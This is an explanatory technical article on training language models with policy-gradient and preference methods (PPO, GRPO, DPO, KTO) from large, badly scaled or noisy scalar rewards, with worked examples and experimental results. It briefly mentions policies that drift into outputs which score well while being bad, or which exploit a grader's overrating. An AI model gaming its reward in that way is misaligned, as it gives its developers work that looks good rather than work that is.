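# Policy-gradient and preference-based training of language models from noisy, large scalar rewards

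## What are scalar rewards, and how is a language model trained from them?

A scalar reward is a single number that scores one output of a language model. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use these scores to train it further, so that its answers are more helpful or more often correct. The score can come from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human comparisons to score outputs, or from a *verifier*, a program or answer key used to mark outputs right or wrong. It can also come from a language model prompted to act as a judge, or from a real-world outcome, such as whether a forecast comes true. The best-known use of scalar rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the RLHF Book, an online textbook, credits with the success of ChatGPT.

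Two families of methods train a language model from scalar rewards. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, use the score, or a quantity computed from it, as a multiplier in the update. Preference-based methods, such as DPO and KTO, use labels that mark one output in a pair as better than the other, or a single output as good or bad, so scores have to be converted to labels first. The difference matters most when the scores are huge, badly scaled or unreliable, because a multiplier carries the size of a number into training, while converting a score to a label discards its size.

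### The goal of training

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. Seen this way the model is a *policy*, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. Training should raise its expected reward $R(x,y)$. But the reward only stands in for what the developers want, and a policy that maximises it without restraint can drift into text that scores well and is bad by any other standard. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start:

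$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that most methods in this field optimise this same objective.

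The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This follows because the bracket in the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy therefore gives each response its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of the response's reward over $\beta$, with the results rescaled to sum to one.

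Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 80% and the second 20%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The optimal policy gives the second answer a probability of about 40% at $\beta=1$ and 99.98% at $\beta=0.1$. Multiplying both rewards by ten has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1, because the reward and $\beta$ enter the formula only through the ratio $R/\beta$. Adding a constant to both rewards has no effect, because the constant also enters $Z(x)$ and cancels.

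Nobody computes $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Estimating $Z(x)$ from samples works poorly, since rare outputs with high rewards dominate the sum. Matrenok and colleagues estimate that a usable result would take around $10^{40}$ samples when rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta=0.1$. Policy-gradient methods instead approach the optimum in small steps, while DPO and KTO use a rearranged form of the solution.

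### The policy gradient

For a policy with parameters $\theta$, and leaving the KL penalty aside, the direction of steepest increase in expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The trainer samples some outputs, scores them, subtracts a *baseline* $b(x)$ from each score, and changes the parameters so that outputs that score above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. The difference $R-b$ is called the *advantage*. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. A good baseline also gives the gradient estimate from a small sample much lower variance.

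The policy gradient differentiates only the log-probability and multiplies the result by the reward. The grader can therefore be opaque, as long as it returns a number. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, relies on this to combine program checks with model-written grades. However, the reward's scale directly affects the size of the update. An output that beats its baseline by 50 points gets fifty times the weight of one that beats it by 1 point, regardless of what a point measures.

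### What PPO, GRPO, DPO and KTO do with a score

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. A *critic*, usually another copy of the language model with a numerical output, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, and the advantage is the result minus this prediction. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced the batch. Once the ratio has moved outside a narrow band around 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, the gradient for that token drops to zero. The band does not limit the size of the advantage itself.

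GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has no critic. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and gives each the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

which then applies to every token of that output. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, describes a hard question on which 31 sampled solutions fail and one succeeds. With rewards of 0 and 1, the successful one gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18. With rewards of 0 and 1,000 the advantages would be the same.

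DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) uses scores only to decide which output in a *preference pair* is better. It treats a pair that scored 9.0 and 2.0 the same as a pair that scored 5.1 and 5.0. Solving the closed-form optimum for the reward gives $R=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The intractable $Z(x)$ cancels when we subtract the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. The remaining term for each output is its *implied reward*, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. DPO trains the policy to make the better output's implied reward exceed the worse one's.

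KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs, and compares each output's implied reward with a reference point. For feedback that comes as scores, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests labelling outputs above a threshold desirable and those below it undesirable, and giving more weight to outputs whose scores have high magnitude. With this weighting, KTO can use some of the information about the size of a score, which DPO ignores.

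### Where large and noisy scores come from

Reward model scores have no natural units. Reward models are commonly trained to give scores $r$ such that people prefer output $i$ to output $j$ with probability $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Adding 100 to every score would change none of these probabilities. The scores also have no upper limit, because the training loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even though a gap of 5 already means a 99.3% preference and a gap of 10 means 99.995%. Two reward models can therefore rank outputs the same way but produce scores in different ranges. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adjusts for this manually before training, by estimating the mean and scale of the reward on 256 prompts and recalibrating.

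Programs that measure performance score it in their own units, often several at once. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, train models to write solvers for optimisation contests and run each solver on a set of hidden test cases. Scores may span thousands of points on one case and only tens on another. If the scores are simply averaged, the case with the wider range determines the reward, even when the other separates good solvers from bad ones more reliably. Lin and colleagues call this scale dominance. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't fix it, because the division happens after the cases are averaged.

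Some trainers use a log-probability as the reward, such as the log-probability that the model gives to a known correct answer after its reasoning, so they don't need a verifier. This reward is a sum over tokens, so longer answers get rewards of greater magnitude, as Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. If every token has probability one half, a two-token answer gets −1.4 and a 200-token answer gets −139. Log-probability rewards also have an upper limit but no lower one. In an example from *Beyond Prediction* (2026), an agent has four possible actions, and its reward is the log-probability of the right action minus that of a random guess. Near-certainty in the right action gives about +1.4, close to the maximum, while a probability of 0.001 gives about −5.5. Similar extremes appear in on-policy distillation, where a student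 model learns from the difference between a teacher's log-probabilities and its own, and *PowerOPD* (2026) found that they persist throughout training. *RLPR* (2025) reports that a reward based on the likelihood of the whole reference answer also swings with trivial changes in wording, such as synonyms.

Such rewards can still work. In the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, log-probability was the only reward that did well on both short, checkable answers and long answers that no verifier could check. During training, they subtracted the mean reward of the other samples for the same prompt from each sample's reward.

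Forecasting rewards, by contrast, are small but still noisy. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) and *FutureWorld* (2026) both use the usual choice, the negative Brier score $-(\hat p-y)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The score always lies between −1 and 0. Honest probabilities maximise it on average, but not necessarily on a single event. Levy's example is forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. If it does, the right forecast, 1/6, scores −0.69, while an absurd forecast of 100% scores a perfect 0. Over many rolls the right forecast averages −0.14 and the absurd one −0.83, but a training step contains only one roll.

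A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave two model judges the same pairs of answers at a sampling temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The verdict flipped about 14% of the time on average, and 56% of the time for one judge on one reasoning question. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on a set of chat questions, and it returned the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

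Setting a judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts repeatable but doesn't make them correct. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0, showing them every pair in both orders, and measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the first and second position. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, though both had test–retest reliability above 0.95. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by only 0.4 points, so not every judge has a large position bias. A judge like Qwen 3 8B makes a *systematic error*, which always favours the same kind of output. The flips at temperature 1 are closer to *zero-mean noise*, which averages out over enough repeated verdicts.

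### Offset, scale, heavy tails and random error

"Large and noisy" can mean any of four things. Take three outputs whose true worth is 1, 2 and 3:

| Property | Scores that the trainer receives | Order of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Offset: a constant added to every score | 101, 102, 103 | unchanged |
| Scale: every score multiplied by a positive constant | 100, 200, 300 | unchanged |
| Heavy tails: a few scores far from the rest | 1, 2, 3,000 | unchanged |
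| Random error: a separate mistake in each score | 1.9, 1.4, 3.2 | first two swapped |

Subtracting a baseline removes an offset, and changing $\beta$ can compensate for scale in the objective. Heavy tails are part of the distribution's shape, so no single shift or rescaling removes them. Of the four, only random error can by itself change which output scores higher, and when it does, a ranking built from those scores is wrong too.

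The properties can also occur together. The experiments in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* produce heavy tails in two ways: by a power transformation that preserves the order of the scores, and by adding random draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. Ranking would completely undo the power transformation but would only limit the damage from the added draws, since an output with a large positive draw would still rank first.

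*Learning to Present* uses the standard notation for random error, $R_i=R_i^*+\eta_i$, where $R_i^*$ is the true value and $\eta_i$ is the noise. Its program checks have almost no noise, while the noise in its model-graded components has a standard deviation of about 0.10. A trainer can reduce a judge's noise by having it grade the same output several times, but cannot do the same for a forecast, because the event happens only once.

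### Transformation, loss and data

PPO and DPO in their usual forms differ in three ways, though people often compare them as if they differed in only one. They differ in what happens to the reward before it reaches the loss, which loss the trainer minimises, and whether the outputs are freshly sampled from the current policy (*online* training) or come from a fixed dataset (*offline* training). Each of these can be changed without changing the others.

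| Method | What the score becomes | Loss | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | the number, minus the critic's prediction | policy gradient | fresh |
| GRPO | the number, standardised within its group | policy gradient | fresh |
| RiVER (Lin and colleagues) | a rank on each test case | policy gradient | fresh |
| Offline PPO variant (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | +1 or −1 | policy gradient | fixed |
| DPO | better or worse | classification of pairs | fixed |
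| Online DPO | better or worse | classification of pairs | fresh |
| KTO | desirable or undesirable | KTO's loss on single outputs | usually fixed |
| QRPO (Matrenok and colleagues) | the share of reference-model outputs that score no higher | regression | fixed or fresh |

How an error is converted into a reward can be an important choice in itself. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) trains models to predict durations and derives three rewards from the same error: the negative error, a 1 for any prediction within a tolerance, and a score that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the error grows to the tolerance. The paper warns that the negative error, which is unbounded, can make gradients erratic and cause training to collapse, so it uses that reward only as a comparison for the two bounded ones.

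Ethayarajh and colleagues trained an offline variant of PPO on the same fixed preference data as DPO, replacing learned rewards with +1 for the preferred output and −1 for the other. The variant performed as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B, though it was sensitive to its settings. A policy-gradient loss can evidently work without detailed scores or fresh samples, at least on the smaller models and with this kind of data.

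## Why does the size of the reward matter to PPO?

Suppose a PPO run works well, and the developer then multiplies every reward by 100. The ranking of the outputs stays the same, but PPO behaves differently because its learning rate, KL coefficient $\beta$ and critic loss weight are fixed at values that suited the old rewards.

### The update, term by term

PPO minimises a policy loss plus a critic loss. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, write the sum as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+\eta\,\mathcal{L}_V$, where $\eta$ sets the critic's weight and

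$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V(s_t)-\hat R_t\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$, $\hat A_t$ is the token's advantage, $\hat R_t$ is the reward that followed, and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction of that reward from the text so far. The reward model scores only the finished output, so its score is added at the last token. The KL penalty, $-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, applies at every token.

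If an output has a reward of 2 and the critic still predicts 0, the advantage is 2, the squared error is 4, and the derivative of that error with respect to the prediction is −4. If the reward is multiplied by 100 and the prediction is still 0, the advantage is 200, the squared error is 40,000, and the derivative is −400.

| Part of PPO | Effect of multiplying rewards by 100 |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient, without normalisation | about 100 times larger |
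| Critic's squared error | about 10,000 times larger |
| Gradient of the critic's error, at the start | about 100 times larger |
| KL penalty, relative to the reward | 100 times weaker |

A well-trained critic doesn't remove the effect on the policy gradient. If the critic predicts the new rewards perfectly, its predictions are also 100 times larger, so the difference between reward and prediction is 100 times larger too.

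Unlike the other three effects, the weaker KL penalty changes the optimal policy. That policy depends only on $R/\beta$, so multiplying the reward by 100 changes it in the same way as dividing $\beta$ by 100. In the earlier example of two answers with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ still gives the worse answer a probability of about 60%. With rewards of 0 and 100, that probability falls to about $10^{-43}$. Multiplying $\beta$ by 100 as well would restore the old optimum, but the gradient would still be 100 times larger.

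### Why ratio clipping does not bound the first step

PPO's clip acts on the ratio $\rho_t$. When training on a new batch begins, the current policy is the one that produced the batch, so every ratio equals 1 and the clip has no effect. The first step on each batch is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step, scaled by the advantage. The KL penalty doesn't limit the first step of training either, because the policy and the reference model are still identical and the log-ratio in the penalty is zero.

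When the advantage is large, a single gradient step can move the policy far outside PPO's clipping range. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens at 50% each, with a single parameter for the log-odds, and is trained by plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1. The policy samples the first token. An advantage of 1 raises that token's probability to 51.25%, a ratio of 1.025, well inside the common clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. An advantage of 100 raises it to 99.3%, a ratio of 1.99. The clip then sets the gradient for that token to zero, but it doesn't undo the step. The second token's probability is now 0.7%, so the policy will rarely sample it, even if it was the better choice.

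Clipping does restrain later steps on the same batch, and PPO usually takes several. One typical configuration splits each batch into four parts and makes four passes over it, for sixteen steps in total. But clipping only limits changes in the direction the advantage favors. If a token has a negative advantage and its ratio has risen above the clipping band, the minimum in the loss selects the unclipped term, and the gradient keeps its full size. This is sensible because the token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, but it means a huge advantage can also enter the update in these later steps.

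With plain gradient descent, a larger reward scale has the same effect on the policy as a larger learning rate. Wu and colleagues found, in their pairwise variant of PPO, that clipping helped more at larger learning rates, because smaller ones kept the ratio near 1.

### What the Adam optimiser hides

Few people train large models with plain gradient descent. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the parameter by

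$$-\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If every gradient is 100 times larger from the start, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ are both 100 times larger, and the step hardly changes. Adam thus cancels most of the first row of the table, provided that the scale is constant.

*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) measured how the size of the loss affects Adam's updates on 12 Atari games, using an agent that learns the value of each action and has no separate policy. Adam made the updates from all large losses roughly the same size, but losses below about 1 still produced smaller updates, because Adam's $\varepsilon$ is no longer negligible when gradients are small. So Adam protects better against rewards that are too large than against rewards that are too small. With plain gradient descent instead of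 Adam, the agent played about as badly as a random one at every learning rate tested.

Adam helps less when the scale changes during training, because it then only partly corrects for the change. The average $v$ usually covers about the last thousand steps, and $m$ about the last ten, so $v$ adjusts more slowly. If a parameter's gradient has long been constant and then permanently becomes 100 times larger, Adam's steps grow to about 6.6 times their usual size after a dozen updates, then shrink back. Plain gradient descent would take steps 100 times larger.

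Adam moves the critic's parameters by about the same amount per step whatever the reward scale, but the critic's predictions must now change 100 times as much. Until they do, the critic's error enters every advantage estimate. Adam also cannot correct for the weaker KL penalty, because the reward and the penalty are already combined in one gradient before Adam rescales it.

### What a shared network adds

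When the policy and the critic are separate networks, the critic's loss has no direct effect on the policy's parameters. Some implementations save memory by using one network with two outputs, one for the policy and one for the critic. The critic's gradient then changes parameters that the policy also uses, so the size of that gradient directly affects the policy.

The critic is $V=w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the output of the layers it shares with the policy. The gradient that reaches those layers is the prediction error multiplied by $w$. If rewards are 100 times larger, only the error is 100 times larger at the start. But to predict those rewards the critic must increase its output, which it does mostly by enlarging $w$. Once $w$ has also grown 100-fold, a typical error sends a gradient 10,000 times larger into the shared layers. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values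 across many orders of magnitude*, derive that updates to the lower layers grow with the square of the targets' scale. The policy's gradient in the same layers has grown only 100-fold, so the ratio of the critic's gradient to the policy's has risen by a factor of up to 100.

Adam receives only the sum of the two gradients, so it cannot restore the balance between them. Gradient-norm clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, can make this worse for the policy. Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular, each of length 1, and the limit is 0.5. After clipping, the policy's part has a length of 0.35. If the lengths are instead 100 for the policy and 10,000 for the critic, clipping reduces the total to the same length of 0.5, but the policy's part is only 0.005 and the critic's is almost 0.5.

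The closest experimental evidence comes from value learning. Schaul and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games, with one billion-frame run per game. They compared a network with a single output head to one with ten heads on shared layers, which predicted returns over five time horizons with both raw and clipped rewards. Without correction, the heads' losses typically differed about 100-fold across horizons and by even more between raw and clipped rewards. The correction divided each head's errors by a number estimated from the size of its rewards and returns. It made little difference to the single-head agent, which Schaul and colleagues attribute mainly to Adam. It greatly improved the ten-head agent, whose extra heads were almost useless without it. Unequal gradients add up in the same way when a policy and a critic share layers, although that setup differs from ten value heads.

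### A constant added to the reward

Offset is a separate problem from scale. The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. Wu and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+\delta(x)$$

for some function $\delta$ of the prompt alone. Their lemma is that equivalent rewards give exactly the same loss on any set of comparisons, because $\delta(x)$ cancels in $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. The same holds when people rank several answers instead of two. A reward model could score all answers to one prompt near 50 and all answers to another near −50, and human comparisons would provide no reason to correct it. It follows that comparing scores across prompts is meaningless for such a model.

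The main theorem is that DPO and the paper's pairwise method make identical updates for equivalent rewards, which differ only by a term $\delta(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. PPO's updates differ if the critic starts from the same parameters in both cases, because adding $\delta(x)$ to the reward without changing the critic's prediction also adds $\delta(x)$ to the advantage.

This matters because it affects the gradient's variance, even though subtracting any baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Suppose two answers have equal probability and rewards of 1 and −1, and the policy again has a single parameter for the log-odds. Each sample gives a gradient of +0.5, because sampling the good answer makes it more likely and sampling the bad one makes it less likely. If we add 10 to both rewards, the good answer gives +5.5 and the bad one −4.5. The average is still +0.5, but every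 time the policy samples the bad answer, the update makes that answer more likely. Even averaged over 100 samples, the gradient would have a standard error of 0.5, as large as the expected gradient itself.

PPO usually estimates advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), and an uncorrected offset can then be harmful even on average. GAE spreads the final reward back over the tokens, multiplying it by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ for each token further from the end. The proof in Wu and colleagues relies on the offset spreading back in the same way. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95, an offset of 10 adds 10 to the advantage of the final token but only about 0.8 to that of a token 50 places earlier. A positive offset therefore adds more to the advantage of ending the answer now than to that of continuing. Until the critic has learned the offset, PPO spuriously favours shorter answers, or longer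 ones if the offset is negative.

A perfect critic would remove the problem, because its prediction for each prompt would rise by exactly $\delta(x)$, leaving the advantages unchanged. So the theorem describes what happens while the critic is still learning, not a permanent flaw in PPO's objective. But that can take a long time, and an offset that varies by prompt is harder to learn than one shared by all prompts, which the critic can match by adjusting a single bias parameter.

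Even the simple case can be slow, as in the Atari game Skiing. Its rewards are large and negative at every step, while a new value network's predictions start near zero. Schaul and colleagues found that the average prediction could take 500 million frames to become accurate. Starting the network's output bias at a suitable value removed that delay, and the agent passed human-level play in under two billion frames. This was a preliminary test with three runs per setting.

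### The pairwise alternative

The method that Wu and colleagues propose, P3O, drops the critic. It samples two answers to each prompt and uses each as the other's baseline. Before any clipping, its first step follows

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This estimate has the same expected value as the ordinary policy gradient. The derivation uses the policy's expected reward as the baseline and estimates it with the second sample. In the example above, a pair with both answers gives a gradient of +1, and a pair with the same answer twice gives 0, with or without the added 10. Later steps need probability ratios, as in PPO. P3O clips these ratios either separately for the two answers or jointly.

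P3O removes offsets but not scale, so multiplying the rewards by 100 makes its gradient 100 times larger. GRPO removes a per-prompt offset in much the same way, by subtracting the group mean. DPO's gradient points in the same direction as P3O's pairwise gradient, but its weight depends on how far the implied rewards already agree with the label, not on the raw difference in scores.

In experiments on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions, with policies of one and six billion parameters, P3O reached higher rewards than PPO at the same distance from the reference model. On question answering, GPT-4 judged P3O's answers better than PPO's 57.0% of the time. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate on PPO, reused it for P3O, and gave both methods the same number of responses, so the setup didn't disadvantage PPO. But P3O also differs from PPO because it has no critic and treats each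 answer as a single action, and no run added a known offset to the rewards. The results therefore support P3O as a whole but don't show how much harm offsets do in practice.

### Experiments on reward scale

Most of the direct tests of reward scale were done on video games and simulated robots, often with algorithms other than PPO. They are good evidence that scale can determine whether a neural network learns from rewards at all, but weaker evidence about how often this happens when PPO trains a language model.

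*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of multiplying rewards by various constants before training DDPG, an algorithm that improves a policy by following the slope of a critic's value estimates. The effects were large but inconsistent across tasks and constants. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. Layer normalisation, which standardises the activity inside the network, changed the effect of the multiplier. This suggests that the network itself was part of the cause. The paper tested PPO only for other sources of variation.

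van Hasselt and colleagues looked at the gradients themselves. They trained Double DQN, which learns values and has no policy network, on 57 Atari games whose scores differ enormously. For each game they took the median length of the gradient during training. With raw rewards, the middle 95% of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. The standard remedy at the time, cutting every reward to between −1 and 1, reduced this to almost four. Their own method, PopArt, reduced it to less than two, roughly from 1 to 20. No single learning rate could suit the raw-reward range.

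PopArt keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values that the network has to predict, and trains it on standardised targets. Every time $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, PopArt also adjusts the last layer so that predictions in the original units stay the same:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w,\qquad b_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

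Without this correction, doubling $\sigma$ would double every prediction's distance from the mean, including predictions that were already right. In a small regression test, targets ranged from 0 to 1,023, except that one in a thousand was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small learning rate to stay stable on the rare large targets, and it barely improved between them. PopArt could use a learning rate ten times higher. On Atari, Double DQN did at least as well with PopArt as with clipped rewards on 32 of the 57 games. The agents also played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, only the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, because clipping gives a ghost worth hundreds of points the same reward as a 25-point pellet.

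PopArt's running statistics can also cause instability. In the game Asterix, the score counter resets at one million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that PopArt adapted so quickly to these resets that performance collapsed repeatedly, while their own scaling method, which averages over all past data, remained stable.

A2C (advantage actor-critic) is closer to PPO, with a policy and a critic but no ratio clipping. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) first tested it on a chain of nine states, multiplying all rewards by a constant and training 20 copies for 5,000 steps each. Performance fell quickly once the constant was much smaller or larger than 1, while A2C with PopArt did well across several orders of magnitude. On such a small problem, retuning the learning rate for each scale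 could also have restored A2C's performance. On Atari, with eight runs per game, A2C did very badly with raw rewards, even though it used gradient-norm clipping and RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales gradients much as Adam does. PopArt helped a lot. Clipping the rewards worked even better, probably because collecting many rewards of any size happens to be a good strategy in many Atari games.

The widest sweep of reward scales is in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), which tested Disco103, an update rule found by automated search, at seven scales from 0.001 to 1,000. The rule carries a memory from one update to the next, and Luo also ran it with that memory constantly reset to zero. The task was Catch, a small game with a paddle and a falling ball. A separate test on Catch compared A2C with and without PopArt at three of the scales. Each figure below summarises 12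 runs, scored so that 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

| Method | Rewards × 0.001 | Rewards × 1 | Rewards × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.008 | 0.993 | 0.002 |
| A2C with PopArt | 0.005 | 0.975 | 0.996 |
| Disco103 | 0.828 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Disco103, memory reset | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

A2C plays almost perfectly at the reward scale that suited its settings but no better than chance at the other two, even with a gradient-norm limit of 0.5. Adding PopArt fully restores its performance when rewards are large but does not help when they are small. One possible reason for the failure with small rewards is A2C's entropy bonus, a fixed reward for keeping the policy random, which becomes 1,000 times stronger relative to the game's rewards at the smallest scale. Luo does not test this explanation.

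The effect of reward size also depends on the task. On Breakout in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, A2C kept 77% of its normal performance when rewards were one hundredth of their usual size and 92% when they were 100 times larger. On Freeway, another MinAtar game, it kept 0.3% with the smaller rewards and 70% with the larger ones.

Luo also ran PPO with Adam on these two games, at five reward scales from 0.01 to 100, as a comparison for learned update rules. On Breakout, PPO finished within 0.008 rewards per step of Disco103 at every scale, and Disco103 earned about 0.09 at all five scales in separate runs of the same length. On Freeway at the smallest scale, PPO beat Disco103 by about 0.0076 rewards per step. Rewards in that game are never negative, so PPO must have earned at least that much, while A2C earned only 0.00004 in separate runs. PPO with Adam seems to have worked across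 a 10,000-fold range of reward scales in two small games, though the comparison cannot separate Adam's contribution from that of PPO's other details. These games also have no reference model, so they do not test the weaker KL penalty, which is the one effect in the worked example that a better optimiser cannot undo.

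## What does noise in the reward do to policy-gradient training?

Noise in the reward may do little harm if the errors average out over many samples. It does lasting damage when they don't, especially if the policy can learn to produce the outputs that the grader overrates. A developer can correct a badly scaled reward by changing the learning rate and $\beta$, but can't correct random errors this way, because each score is wrong by a different, unpredictable amount.

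### Zero-mean noise adds variance

Suppose the trainer receives $R+\eta$ instead of $R$, where the error $\eta$ averages to zero for every output. The expected policy gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R+\eta-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

The last term is zero because $\eta$ averages to zero for every output the policy can sample. The noise therefore makes individual updates vary more without changing their average.

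Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a general version of this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method without clipping or a critic. An independent error with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ enters the reward at each of $H$ steps, and the trainer averages over $K$ sampled sequences. The gradient estimate $\hat g$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=g,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat g]\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}[\hat g]_{\eta=0}+\frac{\sigma_\eta^2\,H\,W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

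where $g$ is the true gradient, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $W^2$ is the expected value of the largest squared length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ at any step. If a language model's whole answer counts as one action with one score, $H=1$ and $\gamma$ can be 0, so the noise adds at most $\sigma_\eta^2W^2/K$. Doubling the number of samples halves it.

How many more samples does a noisy reward require? One sample contributes $(R+\eta-b)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. If the length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is unrelated to the reward, and the average gradient is small compared with the scatter of single samples, the variance is roughly proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(R)+\sigma_\eta^2$. Matching the precision of a noise-free reward then takes about

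$$1+\frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

times as many samples. That is twice as many when the noise variance equals the variance of the true reward, and five times as many when it is four times as large. If the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the true reward, the factor is 101.

A trainer with a fixed grading budget can buy many cheap, noisy scores or fewer accurate ones. Timor and colleagues show that the best choice minimises $c\,\sigma_\eta^2(c)$, where $c$ is the cost of grading one sample and $\sigma_\eta^2(c)$ is the noise variance at that cost. Averaging $n$ independent scores for one answer divides the noise variance by $n$ and multiplies the cost by $n$, so the product stays the same. Grading $n$ different answers once each reduces the noise term equally and also reduces the sampling variance, so it is the better use of the budget unless answers are expensive to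 generate. If part of the noise is irreducible, the cheapest scores are strictly best.

None of this helps with a systematic error. If the grader adds a bias whose average under the current policy is $B(\theta)$, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate $\tilde g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde g-g\|^2=\tfrac1K\,\mathrm{Var}[\tilde g^{(1)}]+\|\nabla_\theta B(\theta)\|^2$$

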